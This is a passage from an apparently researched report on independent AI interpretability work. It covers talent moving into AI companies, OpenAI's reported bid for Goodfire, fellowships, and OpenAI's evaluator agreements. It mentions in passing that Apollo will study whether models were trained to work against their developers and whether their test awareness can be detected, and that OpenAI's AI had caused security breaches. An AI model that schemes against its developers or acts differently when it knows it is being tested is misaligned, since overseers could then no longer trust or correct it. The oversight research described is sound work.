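Outsiders have less access, but they can choose their own questions and publish what they find, as they did with Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also reported failures of their own tools, but a company can decide not to publish, and readers can't tell how many unfavourable results it has withheld.

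This independence depends on enough skilled people staying outside AI companies. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for these companies. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of some professors, and Hashim thinks access to the technology may attract them even more. AI companies also attract interpretability researchers. Mateusz Piotrowski, for example, helped build circuit-tracer as a fellow and now works for Anthropic.

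OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, which could have been a much larger case. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches. The Information reported separately that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. According to a summary of the reporting by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a senior OpenAI executive proposed paying more than $5 billion, over four times Goodfire's February valuation. The talks ended without a takeover. Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent, with several developers as customers.

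In November, Goodfire agreed to place interpretability researchers at OpenAI, where they will use its software to monitor training and trace unexpected behaviour. The results will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire plans to publish some over time. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire instead, outsiders might have lost one of the few organisations besides the big developers that train dictionaries for large open models.

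### Ways in for outsiders

Fellowships are the most established route. The Anthropic Fellows program produced circuit-tracer, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes a fellows' project on sparse autoencoders that average over a whole turn of a conversation. Fellows get close supervision from the company's researchers, but a fellowship doesn't necessarily include access to Claude's internals; the circuit-tracer project, for instance, used open models. The company also has a say in what fellows work on, so they are poorly placed to test its claims independently.

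Evaluators can get much more access to models inside the company. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the four organizations can see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

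The terms limit what Apollo can report. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main ones. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can explain how these limits affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require evaluators with that kind of access.

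Outsiders can study deployment to a limited extent through data that companies release. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* team page links to a dataset meant to support independent research on how people use Claude. The dataset may help researchers choose realistic prompts for their own experiments, but usage records alone are not enough to study how Claude computes its answers.

Researchers can study large open-weight models without anyone's permission. Stored at one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 Thinking takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it fits on two machines with eight 80-gigabyte H100s each. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the two machines cost $40 an hour. A university group could afford to repeat the test-awareness experiment on such a model, because computing the steering direction takes only a handful of prompts. If the direction changed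 the model's behaviour, the researchers still couldn't search the model's training data for the cause unless the developer had published it.
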